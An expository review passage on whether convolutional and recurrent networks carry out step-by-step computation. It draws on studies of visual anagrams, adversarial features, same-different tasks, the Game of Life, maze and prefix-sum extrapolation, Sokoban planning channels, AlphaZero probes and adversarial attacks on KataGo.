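A test of whether networks use the arrangement of parts should keep the parts the same and change the object they form. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square tiles. In one pair, for example, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, so a classifier that just counts what is in the tiles should fail. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time.

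The 33-pixel BagNet scored 5.5%, so features at the seams between tiles are not enough to find the answer. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. A transformer with similar ImageNet accuracy, but trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%.

ResNet-50's low score might partly reflect the unfamiliar style of the pictures, which look like paintings on a grey background, but its layers provide more specific evidence. At every layer, ResNet-50 represented two different objects made from the same tiles more similarly than two pictures of the same object made from different tiles. In the best transformers, the opposite was true after the middle layers.

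Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised networks' preference for shape but barely improved their scores on these pairs. A network can therefore favour outlines over textures without getting much better at recognising how parts fit together. This is the clearest evidence here on whether networks combine parts, and it suggests that a standard ResNet-50 makes only limited use of how they are arranged.

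### Patterns that people cannot see

Classifiers also use patterns that people do not notice. An adversarial example is a picture with a tiny change, usually invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such changes often exploit real regularities in the data.

They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, which means that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change:

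$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Suppose a faint pattern scores 0.1 on average for dogs and −0.1 for cats, and an invisible change to a picture can shift the score by 0.3. The pattern is a useful feature because it helps classify ordinary pictures, but it is non-robust because an attacker can push the average dog score down to −0.2.

To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a standard network put it in a chosen wrong class. They then relabeled the picture with that class, so one that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

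With wrong classes picked at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information about the new label might leak into the altered images. But in a second version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would consistently give the wrong answer. The networks still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, which makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the main result.

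Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran built some adversarial examples, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

The experiment shows that networks can learn from cues that people would never choose, but it doesn't show how networks combine those cues. The definition allows $f$ to be any function of the whole picture, so a non-robust feature could be a faint local texture or the result of a long computation. The experiment still poses a problem for readable circuits, because an account built only from wheels, windows and fur would leave out any accuracy that comes from patterns people can't see.

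*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which activating one feature also slightly activates others. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a "cat" feature by 0.05. Raising any one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to "cat", which the network can ignore. Raising all 100 together adds 0.5. Ordinary pictures seldom raise them all together, but an attacker can, and can repeat this at each layer.

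*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features, but left open whether the same was true of real ones. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the link in networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 hidden units. They also found that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition to vulnerability to attack.

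Gorton and Lewis studied real classifiers, 18-layer ResNets. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately in networks trained to resist attacks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from artificial networks, because nobody can yet control superposition in a real classifier and see whether attacks become easier. Ilyas and colleagues' account could also explain the autoencoder result. If training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, the autoencoder has fewer features to describe. Nick Cammarata's argument that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's neurons is another reason for caution.

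If Gorton and Lewis are right, a new network could learn from the images with wrong labels because the invisible changes contain small amounts of many useful features. This kind of interference would affect both a template matcher and a network that computes in steps. In a network that computes in steps, an attacker could corrupt an intermediate result, such as "wheel here", and the later operations would work correctly on the wrong input.

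## Tasks that cannot be solved by matching local patterns

Most ImageNet photographs contain enough local evidence for a correct answer, so a classifier can do well without relating one part to another. Researchers have designed other tasks to rule this out, and a simple one is judging whether two shapes are the same. No single shape is evidence for "same", because any shape can appear in a matching pair or a mismatched one. Adding up separate scores for the two shapes therefore fails, as it did for two bits in the matching puzzle. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes the obvious alternative, which is to describe each shape and then compare the two descriptions.

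### Same or different

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained networks with two, four or six convolutional layers on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 puzzles drawn in black outlines. The networks learned many of the puzzles about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did consistently worse on puzzles that required judging whether shapes were the same, and stayed close to chance on some of these.

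The two kinds of puzzle used different pictures, so Ricci and colleagues made a new set that could be used for both questions. Each picture had small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background. A four-layer network quickly learned to tell whether the patterns were side by side or one above the other. Learning to tell whether two patterns were identical became harder as the pictures got larger. When the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the training runs never did better than chance, even with 20 million training pictures.

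Making the patterns larger had little effect. A network that memorised patterns should have struggled with the larger ones, because there are 512 possible 3×3 patterns and about 563 trillion possible 7×7 ones. Ricci and colleagues suggested that the network instead learned "subtraction templates", filters with a positive region and a negative region in which matching patterns cancel out. Each template works for only one offset between the two patterns, and two 4-pixel patterns can have about 6,400 offsets in a 60-pixel picture and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel one.

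The templates are a hypothesis. If it is right, the trained network computes in steps, because it subtracts and then applies ReLU, which is how the hand-built network for the matching puzzle compares two bits. But the trained network would need a separate circuit for each arrangement, whereas a person uses one rule.

Larger networks soon did much better. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles with 28,000 training pictures. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets scored above 99% on the basic same-different puzzle while AlexNet performed at chance, and it identifies depth as an important factor. In these tests, however, the same program drew the training and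 test pictures.

*Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2022) tested whether networks trained to judge two shapes "same" or "different" could do so with new kinds of shape. The score was the probability that a network rated a random "same" picture as more likely to be "same" than a random "different" picture, so chance was 0.5. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers all scored above 0.9 on new pictures of the kind used in training. ResNet-50 also did well on polygons that resembled the training shapes, but it scored 0.7 or less on shapes with coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows and bent lines. Deeper ResNets showed the same overall pattern. Outline colour is irrelevant to whether two shapes match, so the networks had not learned a general comparison.

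More varied training helped only partly. Puebla and Bowers trained networks on all ten kinds of shape and tested them on four new kinds, and the ResNets did poorly on three. They tended to answer "same" when the shapes were different.

Puebla and Bowers concluded that learning the relation was beyond current convolutional networks. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, showed that the training method accounts for much of the failure. They used networks of only two to six convolutional layers, which stayed near 50% on most kinds of shape after ordinary training. Then they used meta-learning on the same data. Instead of looking for weights $\theta$ that do well on every kind of shape at once, meta-learning looks for starting weights that do well after one small training step on each kind:

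$$\phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)$$

Here $L_t$ is the error on shapes of kind $t$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and training minimises the error of the adjusted weights $\phi_t$. The six-layer network reached about 95% accuracy or more on most kinds of shape that it had not seen in training. Arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes remained the hardest. These results are not fully comparable with those of Puebla and Bowers, because in meta-learning the network practises on a few labelled examples before it answers. Still, a small convolutional network can clearly learn a fairly general way to compare shapes.

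### Following a line

Tracing a path needs a longer chain of steps. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Pathfinder task, in which each picture has two curved, dashed paths and several shorter distractors. The network must classify pictures by whether two white circles mark both ends of one path or one end of each. Either way, two path ends have circles and two do not, and small patches look much the same, so the answer depends on which ends are connected.

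Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million pictures, with paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. The accuracy of feedforward convolutional networks, which pass a picture through their layers once, fell sharply as the paths got longer. A recurrent network that applied a single layer eight times lost almost no accuracy. It needed at least four repetitions for paths of 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14. One would expect this if a signal spread a little further along the path with each repetition. But the researchers trained and tested each network on paths of a single length, so they did not test whether a network could follow a longer path by running for longer.

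A task can seem to need such tracing and still have a local solution. Funke and colleagues tested whether networks could tell if a picture contained a closed outline among scattered open lines. ResNet-50 was right 99.95% of the time, but a 33-pixel BagNet came close to 90%. Because all the distracting lines were long, a short line segment with a free end occurred only in pictures without a closed outline, and BagNet had learned to use this clue. When Funke and colleagues made some of the distracting lines shorter, BagNet failed and ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 was not relying on that clue. But ResNet-50 fell to around chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines, so it had not learned a general concept of closure either.

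### Learning the Game of Life

Nobody knows exactly which steps a network should take in these visual tasks. Conway's Game of Life is more useful in this respect because its rule is known and each generation is a natural step. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) constructed a small convolutional network that computes the rule exactly.

Let $c$ be 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, and let $N$ be its number of live neighbours. The first layer applies two 3×3 filters, and the second combines their outputs:

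$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(N + 0.1c - 3)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(N + c - 2)$$
$$v = \text{ReLU}(u_2 - 10u_1)$$

The filter for $u_2$ detects whether there are enough live cells, and the filter for $u_1$ cancels that result when there are too many. A simple example is three live cells in a horizontal row.

| Cell | $c$ | $N$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $v$ | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the row | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | alive |
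| Either end of the row | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| Directly above or below the middle | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| Directly above or below an end | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |

The horizontal row becomes a vertical one, as the rule requires. A live cell with three neighbours gives $u_1 = 0.1$ and $u_2 = 2$, so $v$ is again exactly 1. With four neighbours, $u_1 = 1.1$ and $u_2 = 3$. The cell dies because 3 − 11 is negative.

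Since $v$ is always 0 or 1, the output is a new board that the next pair of layers can process in the same way. A last layer pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The hand-set network does not strictly need this layer, but it helps in training. A network for *n* generations has 2*n* + 1 layers and 23*n* + 2 weights, so five generations take 11 layers and only 117 weights.

Springer and Kenyon then tried to train networks of this design from random weights. They trained 64 copies of each version on a million random boards and counted a copy as successful only if it predicted every cell correctly. With the minimum number of channels, 3 of the 64 copies (4.7%) learned to predict one generation, and none learned to predict two or more.

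Extra channels helped. With three times the minimum number of channels, more than half of the copies learned one generation, and with four times the minimum, more than half learned two. Fewer than half learned three, four or five generations, even with 24 times the minimum. With eight times the minimum, some copies learned three or four generations, but none learned five.

The smallest networks also depended heavily on luck. When Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to success and reversed the sign of one at random, training failed about 20% of the time. The training boards mattered too. When 35% of their cells were alive, 14% of the minimal networks learned one generation, about three times the rate with 30% alive. Springer and Kenyon interpret the results through the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks train well because some small part of them happens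 to start with suitable weights, which is more likely when there are more channels.

A network may therefore be capable of a computation that training does not find, so failure on same-different puzzles or Life does not show that convolutional networks cannot carry out the steps. Weights written by hand show that a network can carry them out, but not that trained networks do. Success in training does not settle the question either, because Springer and Kenyon judged their networks by the final board, which a network with many spare channels could reach without forming the boards in between.

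Later work on Life supports this. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the minimal network never learned three or more generations, and that gradient-free training methods behaved similarly. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) replaces ReLU with a learned polynomial and considers only a single generation. As a cell's live neighbours increase, its next state goes from dead to alive and back to dead. One ReLU unit can't rise and then fall, so the hand-built network needs two of them and a subtraction. A quadratic can do this alone. If $x = N + 0.5c$, then $0.5 - (x - 3)^2$ is positive exactly when the cell should be alive. A network with a better-suited activation function does in one operation what takes a ReLU network two layers, so the difficulty of learning a step depends partly on which operations the designers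 provide.

### Training on small problems and testing on large ones

Some tasks, unlike ordinary image classification, come in longer versions, so researchers can use them for the extending test. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) ran this test on three tasks.

The first task is prefix sums. The network receives a string of bits and must output, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For the input 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The second task is to mark the shortest path through a maze. The third is to find the best move in a chess puzzle, whose difficulty is measured by how well human players do on it. An answer with even one wrong bit or pixel counts as wrong.

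Schwarzschild and colleagues used recurrent networks that repeatedly apply one residual block of four convolutional layers, with the same weights each time. They compared these with ordinary ResNets that were identical except that every block had its own weights. Both kinds were more than 99% accurate on new 32-bit strings, the length used in training.

On 40-bit strings, a 44-layer ResNet got 25% right and a recurrent network of the same effective depth got 31%. Running the recurrent network for more iterations, without retraining, raised its accuracy above 90%. In the maze task, networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% with five extra iterations.

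The networks produce a provisional answer after every iteration, and these answers look like stages of an algorithm. For prefix sums, the bits settled in order from the start of the string to the end. In one maze, the network had marked two routes out of the starting square by the fourth iteration, and by the seventh only the correct path was left. By the ninth, a few pixels were wrong again.

### Why extra iterations did harm

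Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this decay "overthinking". A block that runs many more times than it did in training can gradually corrupt its own activations, and the original problem may be lost with them. Their first remedy, which they call recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the problem $x$ at every iteration. If $\phi_k$ is the activations after iteration $k$ and $r$ is the block, the update changes from $\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1})$ to

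$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x])$$

where the brackets mean that the block receives both sets of channels.

The second remedy changes the training. Bansal and colleagues run the block for a random number of iterations, treat the result as a new starting point, and train the block to reach the answer after a random number of further iterations. The block then has no reliable information about how many times it has already run, so it has to learn an operation that improves a partial solution at any stage, rather than one that works only on, say, the fifth pass.

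The table compares an ordinary ResNet, the earlier repeated block, and a repeated block with both changes. For harder problems, it shows the highest accuracy each network reached at any number of iterations.

| Test | ResNet | Repeated block | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit strings (as in training) | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 48-bit strings | 27.2% | 94.6% | 99.96% |
| 512-bit strings | 0% | 0% | 97.1% |
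| 9×9 mazes (as in training) | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 13×13 mazes | 38.2% | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| 59×59 mazes | 0% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Easier chess puzzles (as in training) | 83.2% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Harder chess puzzles | 61.2% | 78.8% | 82.7% |

Recall accounted for most of the improvement. Recall alone raised accuracy on 512-bit strings to 96.2%, although the network needed about twice as many iterations as with both changes. With only the new training method, accuracy was 11.3%. On the 59×59 mazes, accuracy was 82.7% with recall alone and 0% with the training method alone. The averages cover only networks that reached at least 99% accuracy on their training problems, a threshold that about half of the chess networks missed.

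Bansal and colleagues tested the maze networks on much larger mazes. The networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and got a single pixel wrong in 20 of the other 26. A network trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations solved one 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations, equivalent to 100,004 convolutional layers.

They also flipped one bit of the input mid-run, after a network had solved a 48-bit string, and counted the iterations it took to correct the answer. Correction took the most iterations for bits near the start and steadily fewer for later bits. A change near the start affects more of the later sums, so this is good evidence that the network passes corrections along the string.

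In another experiment, a network worked on one maze for 50 iterations, and then its activations were replaced with those from a different maze. Networks with recall went back to solving the original maze, while those without it never recovered. A network with both changes needed 22 iterations on average to solve a 13×13 maze normally and 29 after the swap, so starting from the wrong maze's solution slowed it down.

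*DART* (2026) continues work on the training method and keeps the recurrent architecture unchanged. It attributes the difficulty of such extrapolation to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

### Ordinary residual networks on the same problems

The ResNets' zero scores on the largest problems are weaker evidence about what the networks learned than they seem. The ResNet in the prefix-sum test has 124 layers, and each layer lets a bit influence positions one position further away. The last answer for a 512-bit string depends on the first bit, 511 positions back, so the network could not have solved these strings whatever it had learned. The largest mazes raise a similar worry, since a winding corridor can be much longer than 124 pixels.

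The smaller jumps are a fairer test because the receptive field of a 124-layer network easily spans 48 bits. Accuracy still fell from 99.8% to 27.2%. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried ResNets of 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, neither of them from the deepest network. These networks had more than enough layers for the longer computation, but training on short strings did not teach them to use the extra layers for it.

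ResNets and recurrent networks trained on the longer strings both scored above 99% on new strings of the same length. Funke and colleagues also point out that any recurrent network that runs for a fixed time can be unrolled into a feedforward one. An ordinary ResNet could therefore match a network that repeats one block by having the same weights in every block. But training on 32-bit strings does not favour that solution over one in which each layer does something specific to short strings. Sharing the weights rules out many such solutions.

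This limits what the experiments show about image classifiers. Convolutional residual blocks can learn a long chain of dependent steps, but the experiments demonstrate this in networks designed to make every block do the same thing. They also show that a ResNet can solve familiar problems almost perfectly without learning a procedure that works on even slightly longer ones.

Chess is the hardest of the three tasks to interpret because the board stays the same size and a puzzle that people find difficult may not need more steps. Extra iterations brought only modest gains, and Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling on much harder puzzles. The provisional answers still hint at computation in steps. In one puzzle that Schwarzschild and colleagues show, the network gave every square equal weight after the first iteration. By the fifteenth, it favoured several rook moves and a queen move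 that would give check. It then settled on the rook, and after that on its destination.

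## Planning inside convolutional networks that play games

A network's provisional answers show that it settles on a chess move gradually, but they don't show what each pass contributes. Researchers have learned much more about a convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

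### The Sokoban network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels that cover the whole board. The network runs through these layers three times before every move, for nine consecutive layers of computation. It also keeps its activations for the next move, so it is recurrent both within a move and between moves.

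The network was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. It received rewards for placing boxes and solving levels, and a small penalty for every step. Nobody gave it the rules of the game or a search procedure.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large ResNet. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. They counted this as a sign of planning, which they defined by behaviour. But good rules of thumb could produce similar behaviour, so finding out whether the agent computed a plan required looking inside the network.

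### Reading and altering the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a network of this design. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square, and did far better than a probe that received the square's contents. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked.

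A successful probe is weak evidence, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. If $g_{x,y}$ is the activations at a square and $w_k$ the probe's direction for prediction $k$, the intervention is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers added the direction for "never" along the short route and the direction for the desired first move on the long route. The agent then solved the level by walking the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, and by pushing the box along the long route in 56–81%. Random directions of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

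### Channels that hold planned moves

These experiments show that the network uses its plans, but not how it makes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of that question for another network of the same design. They could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them as follows.

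| Kind of channel | Number | High activation means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will go in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A planned move in any of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
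| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

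Editing the channels also changed the agent's moves. Edits to the box-movement channels made the agent take a different move that the researchers chose 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for earlier probes. For the agent-movement channels, the rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower rate for agent-movement channels to cases in which the agent was pushing a box, when these channels do not affect the move.

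### How a plan grows

The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Filters between the path channels then extend these path fragments one square at a time.

An idealised filter for "push right" sets each square to the sum of its own value and its left neighbour's, capped at 1. Suppose a row has six squares, with a box on the first and a target on the sixth. The channel starts with a 1 on square 1. After one pass, squares 1 and 2 are active, and after two passes, squares 1 to 3 are. A mirror-image filter works backwards from the target. The last push must start on square 5, so the backward fragment starts there and reaches square 4 after one pass. The two fragments join after two passes, while the forward filter alone would need four to reach square 5.

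Other filters let a plan turn a corner, for example by passing activation from "push right" on one square to "push down" on the next. These filters have smaller weights, so a plan tends to go straight until something blocks it. The real filters are less tidy than this description. Their patterns vary in strength and are often off by a square or two.

Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The filters that copy positive values to the next square copy negative ones too, so a dead end weakens the path that led to it, square by square, until another path can replace it. This is a form of backtracking. In one test level, the network extended a path into a wall, then withdrew it and switched to the correct route. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network kept the path through the wall.

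Two plans can also conflict on the same square. Negative weights connect the short-term path channels, which cover about the next ten steps, so the strongest direction suppresses the others. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

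Separate long-term channels store moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead and are not subject to this competition. If one box must move rightward through a square and another must later move downward through it, the second move stays in a long-term channel until the first is complete, then transfers to a short-term channel.

The account also predicts that the network can mistakenly choose a longer route, because nothing in the path channels measures length. The network should prefer short routes only because they connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter one. The mistake is better evidence for the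 account than another correct solution would have been, because a network that compared path lengths should have chosen the shorter route both times.

### What extra thinking time buys

A long route may need more passes than the network makes before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the plans became longer and more accurate during those steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra computation, it had previously pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

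The agent also learned to delay. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a smaller penalty for the "wait" action, it waited more and circled less. Most of the circling was therefore probably useful because it gave the network time to develop its plan.

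Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. The 2024 study found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best, but reported this with low confidence. The later work found competition between partial routes, in which those with stronger activations prevail. This competition meets a loose definition of search, but differs from the search in a chess program that scores each line of play. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

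The network can also plan on boards larger than 10×10, the only size it trained on, up to a limit. Its final layers accept only that size, so researchers replaced them with a simple readout. The network then solved long zig-zag levels up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones however long it ran, because the path activations faded with distance. Multiplying the weights that maintain these activations by 1.2 let it solve zig-zags up to 25×25, although stronger boosts could leave it stuck in a wrong plan.

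So the Sokoban network passes all four tests for a step, and people can follow much of what it does. Four more networks of the same design, trained separately, developed similar channels and filters. The account still does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its route.

But this network is recurrent, and it plays a game in which short-sighted moves do badly. It can apply the same path-extending filter dozens of times and keep an unfinished plan for later. An image classifier applies each layer once, and its training seldom requires it to find anything like a route.

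### Residual networks without memory

Bush and colleagues removed the recurrence in stages. One version had nine different layers that ran once per move but kept their activations between moves. Probes could decode its planned box moves well only in layers 6 to 8. The probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but changing layer 6 redirected the boxes much more often than changing layer 8 did. The later layers probably still contained the plan after it had been used to choose a route.

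They then trained an ordinary ResNet with 24 blocks, which has to compute everything afresh for each move. Probes for box moves improved until about block 10, and probes for the agent's own moves improved until about block 16. This order makes sense, because where the agent needs to stand depends on where the box is going. In two of four example levels, the network had a workable plan for the boxes by block 10, and some routes changed between blocks.

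The interventions worked too, but most reliably at the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan there and refines it in later blocks. Another possibility is that a "never" signal added so early acts like a wall that the later blocks plan around, in which case the intervention would change the puzzle rather than the plan. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not trace the ResNet's weights as Taufeeque and colleagues did for the recurrent network.

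The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a nine-block ResNet whose plan became more accurate from the early to the middle blocks but did not improve from one move to the next. It solved 97.9% of ordinary levels and 59.4% of medium-difficulty ones, compared with 99.3% and 76.6% for the recurrent network. A residual network can evidently develop a plan over successive blocks, but it has only one pass to do so.

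### What AlphaZero's blocks contain

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Its residual convolutional network takes a position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A separate tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. To test whether the network itself plans, researchers have to exclude this search.

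In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes on each of the network's 20 layers, counting a residual block as one layer, to predict a wide range of human chess concepts. Many of these concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions with hand-written rules.

| Concept | How well probes read it at different depths |
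|---|---|
| Check, or a chance to take the queen | Improves over the early layers |
| Stockfish's overall score | High by layer 10 |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Improves throughout the network |
| Overall threats, and the balance of pieces | Peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |

By layer 10, the probe for Stockfish's score accounted for more than 75% of the variation between positions. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's rules can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so the network itself has to allow for the capture.

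McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. The network seems to work out the consequences of immediate moves, but it could do this without search. For example, whether a side can give checkmate in one move depends on which squares the pieces attack and where the king can go, and a network could check this in a fixed series of steps without comparing different lines of play. Part of the improvement with depth also has a simpler explanation, which is that it takes seven 3×3 convolutions to carry information about a bishop across the board.

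The concepts that peak early and then fade look like intermediate results that later layers use and discard, but they could instead remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. As McGrath and colleagues point out, their probes measure only correlation, so they cannot show that the network uses a mate threat when it chooses a move.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and used puzzles to teach them to four top grandmasters. These concepts are again directions in the network's activations, so they show what the network represents but not how it computes those representations.

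More direct studies of look-ahead in chess have used a transformer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the 15-layer network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studied the same network. In a transformer, information can pass between any two squares within a single layer, so these findings do not carry over to AlphaZero's convolutional blocks. Look-ahead also may not decide the move, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors override it in a chess-playing network. For convolutional residual networks, the Sokoban ResNet is better evidence of planning than AlphaZero.

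### Encircled groups in Go

Go gives a reason for caution about even the strongest game-playing networks. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty, which is an empty point next to the group.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that combines a residual convolutional network with a tree search. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo's search used 10 million position visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

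A simple procedure counts a group's liberties exactly. It starts from one stone, marks every stone connected to it, and counts each empty point beside the marked stones once. The procedure works for any shape, so a network that had learned it would handle rings as well as any other group.

A local approximation might fail on rings. Suppose each stone adds its own liberties to the number it has just received and passes the total to the next stone. In an open chain of eight stones with one liberty, the number at the far end reaches 1 and stays there, because the first stone receives nothing. If the eight stones form a ring, the same liberty is counted again on each trip around it. The total reaches 1 after eight passes, 2 after sixteen and 3 after twenty-four, so a group about to be captured looks safe. Training could produce such a rule without anyone designing it, because the rule gives the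 right answer for almost every group in normal play. KataGo's losses are consistent with this rule but don't prove that the network uses it.

Another explanation, probably part of the cause, is that large rings are so rare in self-play that the network never learned to judge them. KataGo's developers tried to correct this by adding positions from the attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained new opponents, one of which beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. KataGo was trained further on such positions, but another opponent, which used a larger, more oblong ring, still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move. The win rates were lower than against the original program, so the training helped. But if KataGo had learned the exact procedure, a change in the ring's size should not have mattered.

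The search might also fail because a capture is too many moves away for it to reach, in which case more search would eventually help. But the search uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops, and if the network rates a doomed ring as safe in all of them, extra visits mostly repeat the mistake.

Convolution alone doesn't explain KataGo's failure on rings either. The repeated-block networks that solve mazes also use small filters, yet they follow corridors far longer than any ring on a Go board. Their training task required the whole path to be correct, while KataGo could win nearly all its games with a rule that fails on rings.

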